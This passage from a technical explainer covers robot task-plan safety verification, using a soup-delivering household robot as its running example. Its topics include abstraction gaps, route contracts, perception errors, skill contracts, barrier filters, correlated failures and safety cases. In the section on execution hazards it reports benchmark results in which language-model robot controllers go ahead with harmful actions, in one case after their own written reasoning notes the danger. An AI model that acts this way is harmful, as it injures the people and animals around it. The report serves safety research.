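Another approach is to make safety part of the training objective. *SafeVLA* (2025), by Borong Zhang and colleagues, assigns a cost to unsafe events such as collisions and uses reinforcement learning to raise task success while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. The team reports a total cost about 84% lower than the best earlier method's, with slightly higher task success. With this kind of training, a safety filter could have much less to correct.

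A lower average cost does not bound how often the robot causes harm or how severe that harm is. Suppose one policy lightly bumps a cupboard in every run, at a cost of 1 each time. Another causes no harm in 99 runs but pours hot soup on the owner in the 100th, at a cost of 20. The second policy's average cost is 80% lower, but it isn't safer, because it can burn someone.

If every violation adds at least 1 to a run's cost, the share of runs with a violation cannot exceed the average cost per run. This limit is often useless. If training lowers the average from 5 to 0.8, violations could still occur in up to 80% of runs. The average is also estimated from a limited number of runs, which may not include a rare, high-cost accident. Kim and colleagues find that evidence for methods that build safety into the policy is still limited. The engineer therefore still has to count violations in new trials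 after safety training, and 300 runs without a violation support the same 1.0% bound for the safer policy as for any other.

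## How a safe plan becomes an unsafe movement

A robot can break a rule even when its plan has passed the check and every component works as designed. For the seventh step of the soup plan, the robot sends its navigation software a single command, "go to the table". In the plan model, the robot is in the kitchen before this command and in the living room after it, so R2 holds in every state and the plan passes. The navigation software then sends the robot along the shortest route, 7 m through the wet hallway, instead of the 10 m route through the dining room.

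This is an example of the abstraction gap. The plan checker could not apply the rule to the route because only the navigation software had the route, and that software did not have the rule.

### Checking the routes behind each step

Das and colleagues built GARV to close this gap for movement between places. It takes a map, a plan, a monitor for the safety rule, and an action contract for each step. The contract lists every movement and event that the step may cause from a given place. For "go to the table", the contract might contain two routes from the kitchen, one through the hallway and one through the dining room. If "inspect sensor" makes the robot drive to the sensor first, that action's contract should include the drive.

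GARV then runs a product search like the one for R1, except that each state combines the robot's place, the monitor's state and the current plan step. With four rooms, two monitor states and nine positions in the plan (eight steps and "finished"), the soup robot has at most 4 × 2 × 9 = 72 states. The search reaches a state where the robot is in the kitchen, the monitor is at "obeyed" and step seven is about to begin. One movement in the contract takes the robot to the hallway and switches the monitor to "broken", so GARV returns "kitchen, hallway" as a counterexample. If no movement in any contract breaks the rule and the plan can be completed, GARV certifies the plan.

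The certificate is correct provided that the contracts include every sequence of places and events that the robot's software can produce on the map, and the monitor recognises exactly the finite runs that violate the rule. A contract may also include sequences that the robot cannot produce, but a counterexample may then be a false alarm.

Das and colleagues first tried this on 28 plans with known answers. Twelve of the plans concealed a visit to a forbidden construction area. RoboGuard's checker accepted all twelve when given only the listed steps, but rejected them all once the routes were filled in. Five of these hazards came from inspecting an object or mapping a region, actions that hardly sound like travel. The checker still accepted the 14 safe plans, and it rejected the two openly unsafe ones from their listed steps alone. Because the team planted the hazards, the results show that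 the method handles this pattern, but not how often the pattern occurs.

In another 14 cases, SPINE, a language-model planner that works from a map, produced the plans, and RoboGuard produced the rules. RoboGuard wrote the right rule for every map but still accepted two plans whose routes crossed the construction area. It blocked two plans in which SPINE listed the area as a stop, and correctly accepted five safe ones. The other five cases produced no verdict because SPINE described an inspection with two values, an object and a question, while RoboGuard's interface expected one. A robot that treated a missing verdict as approval would have carried out those five plans unchecked.

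### One route or every permitted route

Both experiments checked only the route the navigation software would select, which can be misleading. If a chair blocks the hallway during the check, the software selects a route through the dining room and the soup plan passes. Once somebody moves the chair, the same command sends the robot through the hallway. Unless the software always follows one known route, a certificate has to cover every route it is allowed to choose.

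Das and colleagues built 16 small cases to test this distinction. In one, two routes were equally short. The selected route was safe and the other crossed a forbidden area, so the plan passed a check of the selected route but failed a check of all permitted routes. In another, every shortest route was safe, but permitting one extra move allowed an unsafe detour.

GARV can also look for a safe route and pass it to the navigation software. The team generated 30 maps with a forbidden area on the shortest route and tested each with three limits on the length of the detour. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 tests. Deleting the forbidden area from the map and computing the shortest path is much simpler and gave equally good results in every test, so an engineer could do without GARV for R2. GARV becomes useful when the rule depends on what happened earlier, for example if the robot may enter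 the hallway only after reading a moisture sensor.

A safe route protects the robot only if the navigation software follows it. These tests used maps that never changed, and no robot moved, so they did not measure localisation errors or how a robot's wheels and arm move between two places on the map.

### From plans to simulated runs

*SENTINEL* gets closer to real movement by also checking what a simulated robot does with its plan. It tests language models at three levels:

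- **Translation.** The model turns written safety requirements into LTL, and a program tests whether each formula is equivalent to one written by experts.
- **Plan.** The model writes a plan, which a program checks against the experts' formulas.
- **Trajectory.** The model turns its plan into actions, and low-level controllers carry them out in a simulator. A program merges several runs from the same start into a tree and checks the rules on every branch.

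The last check uses computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that can state that a rule holds on all branches of a tree. Here the tree contains five runs per task, so the check covers only those runs. By the formula for soup spills, five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The table gives the share of formulas that were correct, then the shares of plans and of runs that reached the goal without breaking any safety rule.

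| Model | Correct formulas | Safe, successful plans | Safe, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 67.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |

Of these four models, GPT-5 did worst on formulas and plans but best on runs. Choosing the planner with the safest plans would therefore not have produced the safest robot in this comparison, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

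The third and fourth columns come from different tests, so the drop between them can't be attributed to execution alone. The plans were for 91 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator in which symbolic actions take effect without detailed physics. The runs took place in 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, which does simulate physics. The team had added hazards to these scenes, some of them along the robot's path. Task length also had a large effect. On short tasks, 51.4% of GPT-5's runs were safe and successful, compared with 3.7% on long ones. All of these models date from 2025.

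*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by keeping the tasks the same. It tested six current models on eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The models had the same information about the hazard in every setting. They chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when asked in a chat what a robot should do, 32% when writing a plan, and 47% when controlling a simulated arm one call at a time.

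Three open-weight models account for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% in chat to 80% with the arm, while GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 together showed no measurable change. With only eleven tasks, the difference between the plan and arm results could also be partly chance. The scoring methods differed too, since a language model judged the plans and the simulator's state determined the outcome for the arm.

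Alt's result concerns the choice of actions more than the movement. A model that controls the arm one call at a time chooses each call after the latest observation, so checking the plan it would have written in advance may not cover what it actually does.

### When a proof about the plan carries over

GARV's first condition is a special case of a general one. Let Runs(model) be all the sequences of predicate values that the plan model allows, and Runs(robot) all the sequences that can really occur while the robot carries out the plan, including the moments between steps. A proof that every run of the model obeys a safety rule also holds for the robot if

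```
Runs(robot) ⊆ Runs(model)
```

The abstract model must therefore include every behaviour that the skills can produce. For R2, the original plan model contains only "kitchen, living room", but the robot can produce "kitchen, hallway, living room". The model omits this second sequence, so the proof does not cover the hallway.

Research on abstraction in planning contains similar conditions of varying strength. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) requires every situation that can result from a detailed version of an action to match some outcome of the abstract action. The earlier model of the slipping knob follows this principle by giving "turn off stove" two outcomes.

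The definition of a sound abstraction in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. If a plan provably achieves some condition in the abstract model, then the condition holds after at least one way of carrying out the plan. "Go to the table" passes this test because the robot can go through the dining room and is in the living room afterwards. This is enough for checking whether the table is reachable, but R2 has to hold on every route the robot may take and at every moment along the way.

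A transfer theorem is also limited by the vocabulary of the abstract model. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) proves that any statement a sound abstraction entails also holds in the detailed model, once translated into that model's terms. It also proves that a "goto" action model is a sound abstraction of one based on "move". But if the abstract model has no predicate for the hallway, it entails nothing about the hallway that could carry over to the detailed model.

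### Wrong predicates and stale maps

Even a complete list of behaviours does not help if the check starts from a false description of the room. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) shows an image of a robot that is meant to fetch a book. The robot's gripper is empty, and a radio stands behind it. A vision-language model labels the book as already in the gripper, so the planner skips the step of picking it up.

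Such errors add up quickly because a plan depends on many predicates. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a VLM classified predicates correctly 86.7% of the time on one robot and 98.5% on another, and that a single wrong value can make planning fail. If the soup robot needed ten predicates and their errors were independent, all ten would be right 24% of the time at the lower accuracy and 86% at the higher one.

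Azran and colleagues keep the VLM's uncertainty instead of turning each answer into a plain yes or no. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.8 that the stove is off and 0.9 that the bowl is in the gripper. Treating the two as independent gives four possible states:

| Stove | Bowl | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Held | 0.72 |
| On | Held | 0.18 |
| Off | Not held | 0.08 |
| On | Not held | 0.02 |

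The program selects states from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and the plan must work from every selected state. With a threshold of 0.85, it selects the first two, so the plan has to deal with a lit stove before the robot leaves. A planner that used only the most likely state would send the robot straight to the living room.

In simulated household tasks with GPT-4.1, this method raised the success rate from 40.0% to 86.7% on simple tasks and from 0% to 66.7% on the hardest. These figures measure task completion, not whether the robot obeyed the rules. The method fails when the VLM is confidently wrong. If a burner was lit but the VLM gave a probability of 0.99 that the stove was off, the most likely state alone would reach the threshold (0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89), and the plan would not account for the burner.

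An outdated map can mislead the checker in the same way. If the owner mops the hallway after the robot last updated its map, the map still marks the hallway as dry, and GARV would certify the route through the wet hallway. Das and colleagues list stale maps and missing connections among the things that can invalidate a certificate.

### What happens during a step

Some effects are missing from a model because nobody documented them. In one *SENTINEL* scene, the plan has the robot pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. Both steps look harmless, but opening the cabinet while holding the bottle causes a collision. Swapping the steps may not help, because the open door could then block the way to the bottle. A contract for "open cabinet" would have to include the space that the door, the arm and the held object sweep through.

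A skill can also stop halfway, leaving the robot in a state that the plan model does not contain. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, handles such cases separately, because checking individual commands cannot detect a stalled process or a lost connection to the policy. It ends the affected run and records which component failed. Ending the run may be the wrong response for the soup robot. If the connection drops while the gripper is reaching for the knob, the arm stops and the burner stays lit, so the robot breaks the ten-minute half of R1.

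Other violations occur while a skill is working normally. *SENTINEL* includes 20 tasks in which the robot carries a lit candle to a new place, and a rule requires the flame to stay at least 0.5 m from anything flammable. The plan "pick up candle, go to countertop, put down candle" leaves out the towels on the way, and the controller drove the robot past them with the candle burning. None of GPT-5's 100 runs on these tasks was both successful and safe.

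Newer models have similar trouble. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a scene in which GPT-6 Astra has to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. The model planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it. The benchmark's hazardous instructions, including this one, cannot be completed safely, so the robot should decline them. GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% of these instructions risky when asked, yet caused harm in 39.2% of the runs in which it controlled the robot. In about 37% of those harmful runs, its written thoughts showed that it had noticed a danger and gone ahead. A checker that accepted the plan "close the door, keeping clear of the cat" would have accepted a plan that no movement could carry out.

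Across the twelve VLMs that Chang and colleagues tested as robot controllers in this benchmark, mistakes about the hazard or the victim explained 8.7% of the harmful runs. More often, in 48.7% of those runs, the model never mentioned the victim or never mentioned that the source of the hazard was dangerous. The equivalent for a plan checker would be having no predicate in its model for a cat in the scene.

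### Safe movements in an unsafe order

Conversely, a sequence of safe movements can be unsafe. Suppose the planner leaves out "turn off stove". The robot lights the burner, heats the soup, pours it without spilling, and carries the bowl through the dining room. The gripper never comes within 0.30 m of the owner, so a filter for R3 has nothing to correct. But the robot has left a lit stove behind, which breaks R1. *HomeGuard* (2026) lists this hazard as "Unattended Heat" among 33 household safety principles.

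A check of a single movement can't detect the violation unless it also includes the state of the burner. Driving out of the kitchen is harmless with the stove off and dangerous with it on, even though the wheels turn the same way. Testing the skills separately doesn't help either. If an engineer tests "carry bowl" 300 times, the stove will probably be off every time, and all 300 runs will pass. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes the general problem that locally safe actions can combine into a hazardous whole.

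Language models are also worse at judging sequences than single actions. In *CAPSafe*, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe single actions, but only 78.2% of its long household plans were both safe and successful. None of the other eight models reached 65%. Part of the difference is that a plan must also complete the task, but plans also introduce a kind of hazard that single actions rarely show. About seven of the roughly twelve potential hazards in an average scene concern the condition the robot leaves the room in, such as a burner left on or a fridge left open.

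Skills that each finish within their time limits can also break a rule together. Suppose the robot lights the stove, heats the soup for six minutes, fetches a bowl from a kitchen cupboard, stirs the soup, and turns the knob to switch off the burner. If fetching and stirring may each take two minutes and turning the knob may take one, the burner can stay on for eleven minutes, one minute longer than R1 allows, even though every skill passes its own test.

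## Combining plan-level and policy-level safeguards

Adding up the skills' time limits would have shown, before the robot moved, that the burner would stay on for eleven minutes. Someone must first write down a limit for each skill, verify that the skill keeps to it, and give the limit to the plan checker. In most proposals for combining the two levels, one level similarly provides a guarantee that the other uses as an assumption. The proposals differ in what the guarantee covers and how good the evidence for it is.

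### Planning over trusted controllers

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) is an early proposal that gives the strongest guarantee. It divides the floor into convex regions and, for each pair of neighbouring regions, uses a simple controller that drives the robot from any point in one to the other without entering a third. A synthesis program then searches for a strategy that moves the robot only with these controllers and satisfies the rules however the environment behaves within the stated assumptions.

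For the soup robot, the program would have to replace the single command "go to the table" with "kitchen to dining room" and then "dining room to living room". Neither controller can take the robot through the wet hallway, so R2 holds throughout the drive. The way the controllers work also satisfies the condition from the previous section that the robot must not produce any behaviour missing from the plan model.

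This is formal evidence, but the proof assumes that the sensors are always right, that the map is complete, and that the robot can move in any direction at a chosen speed. If an assumption fails, for example because somebody carries the robot to another room, the strategy will probably have no valid next move, and the robot will stop. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' version, the robot can also switch an action on or off only when it enters a new region, so if a rule required a warning sound whenever a person appears, the sound might not start until the next doorway.

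The method extends to other robots, such as ones that steer like a car, if suitable controllers exist. That condition is reasonable for a wheeled base but much harder to meet for an arm driven by a VLA, because nobody can prove that the VLA always moves the bowl from the counter to the table without doing something else on the way.

### Contracts between skills

For learned skills, engineers can replace the proof with a contract, which specifies what a skill requires at its start and what it ensures during and after execution. One skill can follow another if its contract allows it to start in every state where the other might end.

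*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) turns this into a rule for a whole collection of skills. For any two skills, the end states of one must be entirely within the start states of the other or not overlap with them. Suppose "pour soup into bowl" leaves the bowl between 60% and 85% full, but the engineer has tested "carry bowl" only up to 80%. Only some of the end states are within the tested range, so the rule rejects the pair. The engineer can make the robot pour less or test the carrying skill with fuller bowls.

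R3 has to hold between the start and end states as well, so matching those states is not enough. The contract for "set bowl on side table" must therefore include the minimum distance as a condition that holds throughout the action.

A learned skill will sometimes break its contract, so the engineer also needs a failure rate for each one. The rates combine by a simple rule:

```
chance that any skill fails ≤ sum of the skills' failure rates
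```

If a plan uses ten skills that each fail at most 1% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10%. If the failures were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%, but the 10% limit holds even when they are not, for example because a slippery gripper affects several skills at once. It requires each skill's 1% limit to hold in the states where the earlier skills actually leave the robot.

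To keep the total at 1%, the engineer can allow each of the ten skills 0.1%. For 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, the chance of a wrong bound must be at most 0.5% per skill. By the calculation used for the soup spills, this requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.005, or 5,296 clean trials of each skill. At five minutes per trial, the 52,960 trials would take about six months of continuous testing.

By comparison, 299 clean runs of the whole task support the same 1% claim. Testing skills separately is therefore inefficient if the robot only ever follows one plan. It is worthwhile when the same skills appear in many plans, or when the engineer retrains one skill and has to repeat only that skill's trials. The engineer can also divide the risk unevenly among the skills. If only pouring, carrying and setting down can spill the soup, the 1% limit for R4 covers only these three skills, and 1,227 clean trials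 of each are enough.

Even thousands of failure-free trials bound only the average failure rate over the start states in the test. Suppose the carrying skill spills only when the bowl is very full, and then 4% of the time. If 2% of the test runs start with a very full bowl, the average failure rate is 0.08%, which is within the limit. But if the pouring skill always fills the bowl that high, the robot will spill in 4% of deliveries. Neary and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring the minimum success rate from every permitted start state, but this is much harder to test than an average.

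### Deriving each skill's target from the whole task

An engineer who divides the risk among skills by hand may set too high a reliability target for a difficult skill. Neary and colleagues automate the division. Their high-level model is a Markov decision process in which each action is a skill that leads to the next state with some probability and otherwise to a failure state. Given a target for the whole task, such as a 95% chance of reaching the goal, an optimiser works out which skills to use and how reliable each must be. Reinforcement learning then trains the skills separately. If a skill falls short, the program enters its measured success rate into the model and plans again.

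Suppose the soup robot needs a 95% chance of delivering the soup. It pours successfully 99% of the time and carries the bowl successfully 95% of the time, so its overall chance of success is only 94%. In a longer plan, the robot puts the bowl on a tray on its base (99%), drives (99.5%), and lifts the bowl off again (99%). Including pouring, this plan has a 96.5% chance of success. The optimiser would choose the tray and spend no more training time on carrying.

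Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its target, some combination of the skills meets the target for the whole task. In simulated tests, including mazes that the agent sees only through its own camera, the program planned around difficult skills and did not train those it didn't need. It could also reuse trained skills in a new maze and correctly predict, before taking a step there, that they would meet the target. The framework first appeared in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), and the later paper added the camera-based tests.

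The proof is formal, but the success rates it uses are estimates from sampled runs, so the claim about an actual robot is statistical. The method also assumes that something reliably detects when a skill has finished. If a turn of the knob is falsely detected, the robot starts the next skill from a state outside the contract.

The success rate reflects safety violations only if they count as failures. In the main example, touching lava ends the task, so every violation lowers the success rate. For the soup robot, the engineer would have to count a delivery that breaks R3 as a failure.

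### A plan checker above a run-time safeguard

Neary and colleagues' contracts come from an engineer or the training process. Obi and colleagues instead generate a "task safety contract" for each command. A language model lists the hazards, and a program matches them to templates written by people. The contract contains invariants, as well as guards that must hold before a particular action and abort conditions that must never become true. For the soup robot, an invariant could be R1's "the stove is off or the robot is in the kitchen", and an abort condition could be "a person is within 0.30 m of the gripper".

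The system, SafeGate, uses the same contract twice. Before the robot moves, a checker steps through the plan and tests every condition. While the robot works, a monitor tests guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. Together, the two checks catch errors in the plan and deviations from it, but the monitor can miss a person who leans in and back out during a single action. R3 would still need a filter that runs many times a second.

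The published numbers cover only SafeGate's decision whether to accept a command, which comes before the contract. On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. RoboGuard, the guardrail that derives its rules from a map, authorised 39% of the unsafe commands in the same test. Obi and colleagues describe the real-robot results for the contracts and the monitor only in words, so the combination has no measured violation rate.

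SAFER connects a plan review to a control barrier function (CBF). Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, have one language model write the plan and a second one criticise it. The second model also lists constraints for each robot, such as "must stay away from users". A parser turns these into barriers, and the filter enforces them during the movement. (Khan and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Wang and others on cross-layer supervision, which they describe as ensuring safety at the level of the motion policy.)

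On 40 simulated tasks with up to three robots, SAFER reduced safety violations by 47% with GPT-4o. The paper also reports a 77.5% reduction with DeepSeek-R1, but the baseline was GPT-4o without SAFER, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger model. A language model counted the violations by reading the plans, so these figures do not measure what the barriers contribute. Even with SAFER and DeepSeek-R1, it found about eight violations per task.

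One hardware demonstration used the barriers while two arms on wheeled bases packed a spray can into a box. When a person approached, one arm moved back, and the robots then finished the task. A motion-capture system tracked the objects and a helmet on the person, so the test avoided most of the perception problems robots would face in a home. The demonstration is empirical evidence from a single task that the parts can work together.

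### Filters that enforce common-sense rules

An ordinary collision filter would let a robot carry soup over a laptop, because the air above the laptop is free space. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang et al., 2024) adds rules against such motions to the filter. The system builds a labelled 3D map from 50 to 200 camera images. It then asks GPT-4o a separate question for each pair of object and spatial relationship, such as whether a cup of water may be above the laptop. It asks each question several times and takes the majority answer.

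To turn "not above the laptop" into a barrier, a program copies the points on the laptop's surface, shifts the copy upward beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The filter keeps the gripper outside this shape. If GPT-4o flags an object as needing caution, the filter also makes the gripper approach it more slowly. When the gripper holds a dry sponge, these extra restrictions don't apply.

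Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that people steered by remote control, with 40 trajectories per method. When the arm held a cup of water near a laptop and books, it broke at least one constraint 59.4% of the time without a filter and 41.9% of the time with a purely geometric filter. The new filter had no violations in this or any other scene. But the test counts violations of constraints that the system itself generated, so it shows that the filter enforces those constraints but not that they are complete.

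In a separate test of the rules, GPT-4o was asked about one pair at a time. It found 99% of the constraints that people had listed, but only 60% of those it proposed were on the list. The rest would restrict the robot without a recognised reason. The team adjusted the prompt until it did well on their validation data, so accuracy in a new kitchen may be lower. The scenes were also static. The rule against tilting the cup is only a penalty in the optimisation, so the filter may override it. For R4, this filter would make tilting less likely but not rule it out.

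A robot that moves through a building needs rules for places it has not yet seen. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, in which a VLM derives these rules from the camera image while the robot drives. If the image shows a wet-floor sign, the VLM can return `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` as an unsafe area. A segmentation network finds the sign in the image, a depth camera locates it on the floor, and a CBF keeps the robot out of the area around it. If the owner puts up such a sign after mopping, the soup robot could derive R2 by itself.

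In simulation, CORE stopped the robot from entering a forbidden area in 28 of 30 runs. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the building succeeded in 5 of 30, and a collision filter succeeded in none. On a real Spot robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 violations. The team traced every failure in both settings to a wrong rule or a wrong location rather than to the barrier.

CORE also provides a probabilistic certificate that the robot stays safe on at least 90% of its trajectories. The certificate depends on how often the VLM detects an unsafe area, which the team estimated from 100 images. In simulation, the robot failed in two of 30 runs. Ravichandran and colleagues see this success rate of about 93% as confirmation, but the result is also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 20%. The VLM also has to produce the rule before the robot reaches the hazard. It takes 4.1 seconds per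 image, during which a robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 m. In some of the failed runs, it recognised the hazard only after the robot had reached it.

### Replanning after an alarm

Information also has to flow from the movement back up to the plan when a skill fails or a monitor raises an alarm. In SAFER, if an arm cannot grasp an object, a feedback module reports the cause to the planner, which writes a new plan for the other language model to review.

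Research on temporal logic offers a more rigorous version. *Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces* (Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas) describes a method that updates the robot's model with what it learns on the way, then verifies the plan again and revises it if necessary. *Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to handle unknown obstacles as the robot discovers them, without repeating the computation for the temporal logic formula. Information from the movement level can also help before anything goes wrong. In *A Multi-layered Synergistic Approach to Motion Planning with Complex Goals* (Bhatia, Maly and colleagues, 2011), the high-level planner uses information from a low-level search for feasible paths, so it can avoid plans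 that the robot would struggle to carry out.

When the soup robot replans, the safety check must account for what happened under the old plan. Suppose the robot drops its spoon five minutes after lighting the stove, and the planner starts again. If the monitor for R1 also restarts, its clock resets to zero and the burner may stay on for fifteen minutes in total. The checker should keep the monitor's current state and the elapsed time, and check the new plan from there.

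The new plan also has to start from the robot's current state. If the alarm came while the robot was holding the pot, the first step cannot be "turn off stove", because the robot's only gripper is full. The burner also stays lit while a language model writes and reviews the new plan. It therefore seems sensible for the robot to carry out a short, pre-checked plan for making the kitchen safe before it works on a new way to deliver the soup.

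### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. For example, if a plan checker and a filter each miss a laptop on the robot's path in 1% of cases, and their failures are independent, both would miss it in 0.01% of cases, or one in 10,000.

Suppose each layer misses 1% of hazards, and half of those misses happen because the camera does not recognise the laptop under a newspaper. The checker has no predicate for the laptop, and the filter has no barrier around it. Both layers therefore fail together in at least 0.5% of cases, fifty times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Adding another layer that uses the same camera image would barely reduce this figure.

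Several of the systems above have such a common cause of failure. If an object is missing from the map, the filter by Brunke and colleagues neither queries GPT-4o about it nor creates a barrier for it. In SAFER, the language model that reviews the plan also writes the barrier constraints. If it misses the danger of hot soup near a child, the plan passes review and the filter allows the movement. Feng and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that faults rarely stay in the layer where they start, and that corrupted perception can lead to unsafe actions that a high-level check does not detect.

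Repeated looks by the same system are not independent either, as with the robot's two looks at the burner. The VLM in CORE correctly identified the unsafe areas in 85% of test images. If its errors were independent, it would miss the same area in three images only 0.3% of the time. To allow for correlated errors, Ravichandran and colleagues reserve a third of the permitted risk for cases where the VLM never detects the hazard, and use cautious detection rates for the rest.

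The most direct way to keep both layers from failing together is to give them different sources of information. A temperature sensor above the stove can detect heat even if the camera misses a flame, and a laser scanner can detect a person in the dark. An engineer can also test for common causes of failure by covering the laptop, dimming the lights or blocking the camera, and counting how often both layers fail in the same run.

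### Guarantees with assumptions that do not match

The failure probabilities of two layers can be multiplied when both protect against the same hazard. Often the layers cover different rules, such as a plan proof for R1 and a filter for R3, and the robot is safe only if both work. Their guarantees combine only if each component's assumptions hold while the others are running. The table lists some of these assumptions for the soup robot.

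| Component | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plan proof for R1 | The burner is off within ten minutes | Turning the knob takes at most one minute |
| Skill "turn off stove" | The burner is off within one minute in 99.9% of runs | Nothing holds the arm back |
| Filter for R3 | The gripper stays at least 0.30 m from people | It may stop or withdraw the arm at any time, and the measured distance is off by at most 0.05 m |
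| Camera system | The measured distance is off by at most 0.05 m | Lighting and clothing resemble those in the test images |

Each row may be correct, but the skill's one-minute limit depends on nothing holding the arm back, and the filter must be free to hold it back. Whenever the filter steps in, the limit and the plan proof that relies on it are both unsupported. The engineer should test the skill with the filter switched on and people nearby, since that is how it will run in the kitchen.

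The last two rows do match, as long as the kitchen looks like the test images. A perception contract makes this kind of link explicit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a contract as assigning a set of possible outputs to every true state. The real perception system's output must lie in that set across a stated range of environments, so a proof can use the set in place of the neural network. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and for landing aircraft, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Because these contracts come from data, the proofs are only as reliable as the match between that data and the conditions in which the system is later used.

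A similar method works for yes-or-no facts. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set includes both "stove on" and "stove off", the shield stops the robot from leaving the kitchen. As with KnowNo, the probability applies to each decision separately, so the risks add up over a task.

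### A stopped arm and a lit stove

Suppose the robot lights the burner at 12:00 and reaches for the knob at 12:06. The owner is leaning against the counter beside the stove, and turning the knob would bring the gripper within 0.20 m of the owner, so the filter stops the arm. At 12:10 the owner is still there, and the robot has broken R1 even though the plan was correct, the filter enforced R3, and no component failed.

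Some safeguards that stop the robot would make this worse, because stopping is a safe default only if nothing dangerous continues in the meantime. In SafeGate, a violation stops the robot permanently, and the monitor rejects every further action. This prevents a faulty planner from overriding the halt, but it also prevents the robot from turning off the stove after the owner has left.

An engineer can find this conflict before the robot runs by adding "the filter stops the arm" to the plan model as a possible outcome of every arm movement. If the owner may stay by the stove for any length of time, synthesis will find no strategy that satisfies both rules once the stove is lit. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a smaller case. They wrote ten restrictions for a robot that herds animals, and the program at first could not build a controller. One rule required the robot to start herding any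 cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse, another did the same for dogs, and a third forbade herding a cat and a dog at once. They resolved the conflict by giving dogs priority.

Priorities are also the simplest way to handle the conflict in the kitchen example. Tumova and colleagues mention a weighted version of signal temporal logic (STL) that can express which parts of a specification matter more. If R3 outranks R1, the arm waits and the burner stays on. With the opposite order, the gripper reaches past the owner towards a hot stove. The robot still breaks one rule in either case. The right order may also change, because a pot that has boiled dry is more dangerous than a gripper 0.25 m away.

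A time budget can prevent the violation if interruptions are short. Heating takes six minutes and turning the knob takes up to one, so the robot can wait up to three minutes in total and still meet the limit. If the owner might block the stove for five minutes, the robot has to reach for the knob after four minutes, and the soup will be lukewarm. If there is no limit on how long the owner may stay, no time budget can guarantee that the violation is prevented.

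A fallback plan avoids the blocked action. The robot could ask the owner to turn the knob, which is easy but depends on the owner listening. It could also close an electric gas valve by radio. The fallback has to work from every state in which the filter can stop the robot, including one where the arm is holding the pot. Closing the valve by radio does, because it does not need the arm.

| Remedy | Result for the soup robot | Remaining weakness |
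|---|---|---|
| Priority for R3 | The gripper keeps its distance | The burner may stay on past ten minutes |
| Time budget | Both rules hold for interruptions of up to three minutes | Longer interruptions still break R1 |
| Request to the owner | Both rules hold if the owner reacts in time | The owner may not hear or understand |
| Electric gas valve | Both rules hold wherever the owner stands | The valve or its radio link may fail |

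These remedies work best in sequence. The robot can first use the three spare minutes, then after eight minutes ask the owner to step aside or turn the knob, and after nine and a half minutes close the valve. The priority matters only if the valve fails too. With the valve in the plan model, the ten-minute half of R1 no longer depends on the arm, so the engineer can prove it assuming the valve works. The valve should have its own timer and close by itself if it loses contact with the robot. Otherwise a crash of the robot's computer could stop the arm and also keep the valve from closing.

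## Putting the evidence together for release

With the gas valve installed, each of the soup robot's four rules has a proof, a filter or a set of trials to support it. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to allow the robot into a home. A common basis for such decisions is a safety case, which British regulators have long required for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. It starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, and each of the smallest needs evidence.

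For the soup robot, the claim could be that, with this software, the robot can heat soup and carry it to one seated adult in this flat without causing a fire or a serious injury. The argument has to show that the four rules cover the serious hazards, that the robot obeys the rules, and that it will detect when an assumption behind the evidence stops being true. The hazard analysis has to support the first point. It is easy to overestimate how well the rules cover the hazards, because a missing rule doesn't show up in the test results. The table covers the other two points.

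| Rule | Level | Method | Evidence | Assumptions | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, leaving | Task plan | Model checking, with a knob that may slip | Formal | The robot reads the burner correctly | A heat sensor must agree with the camera before the robot leaves |
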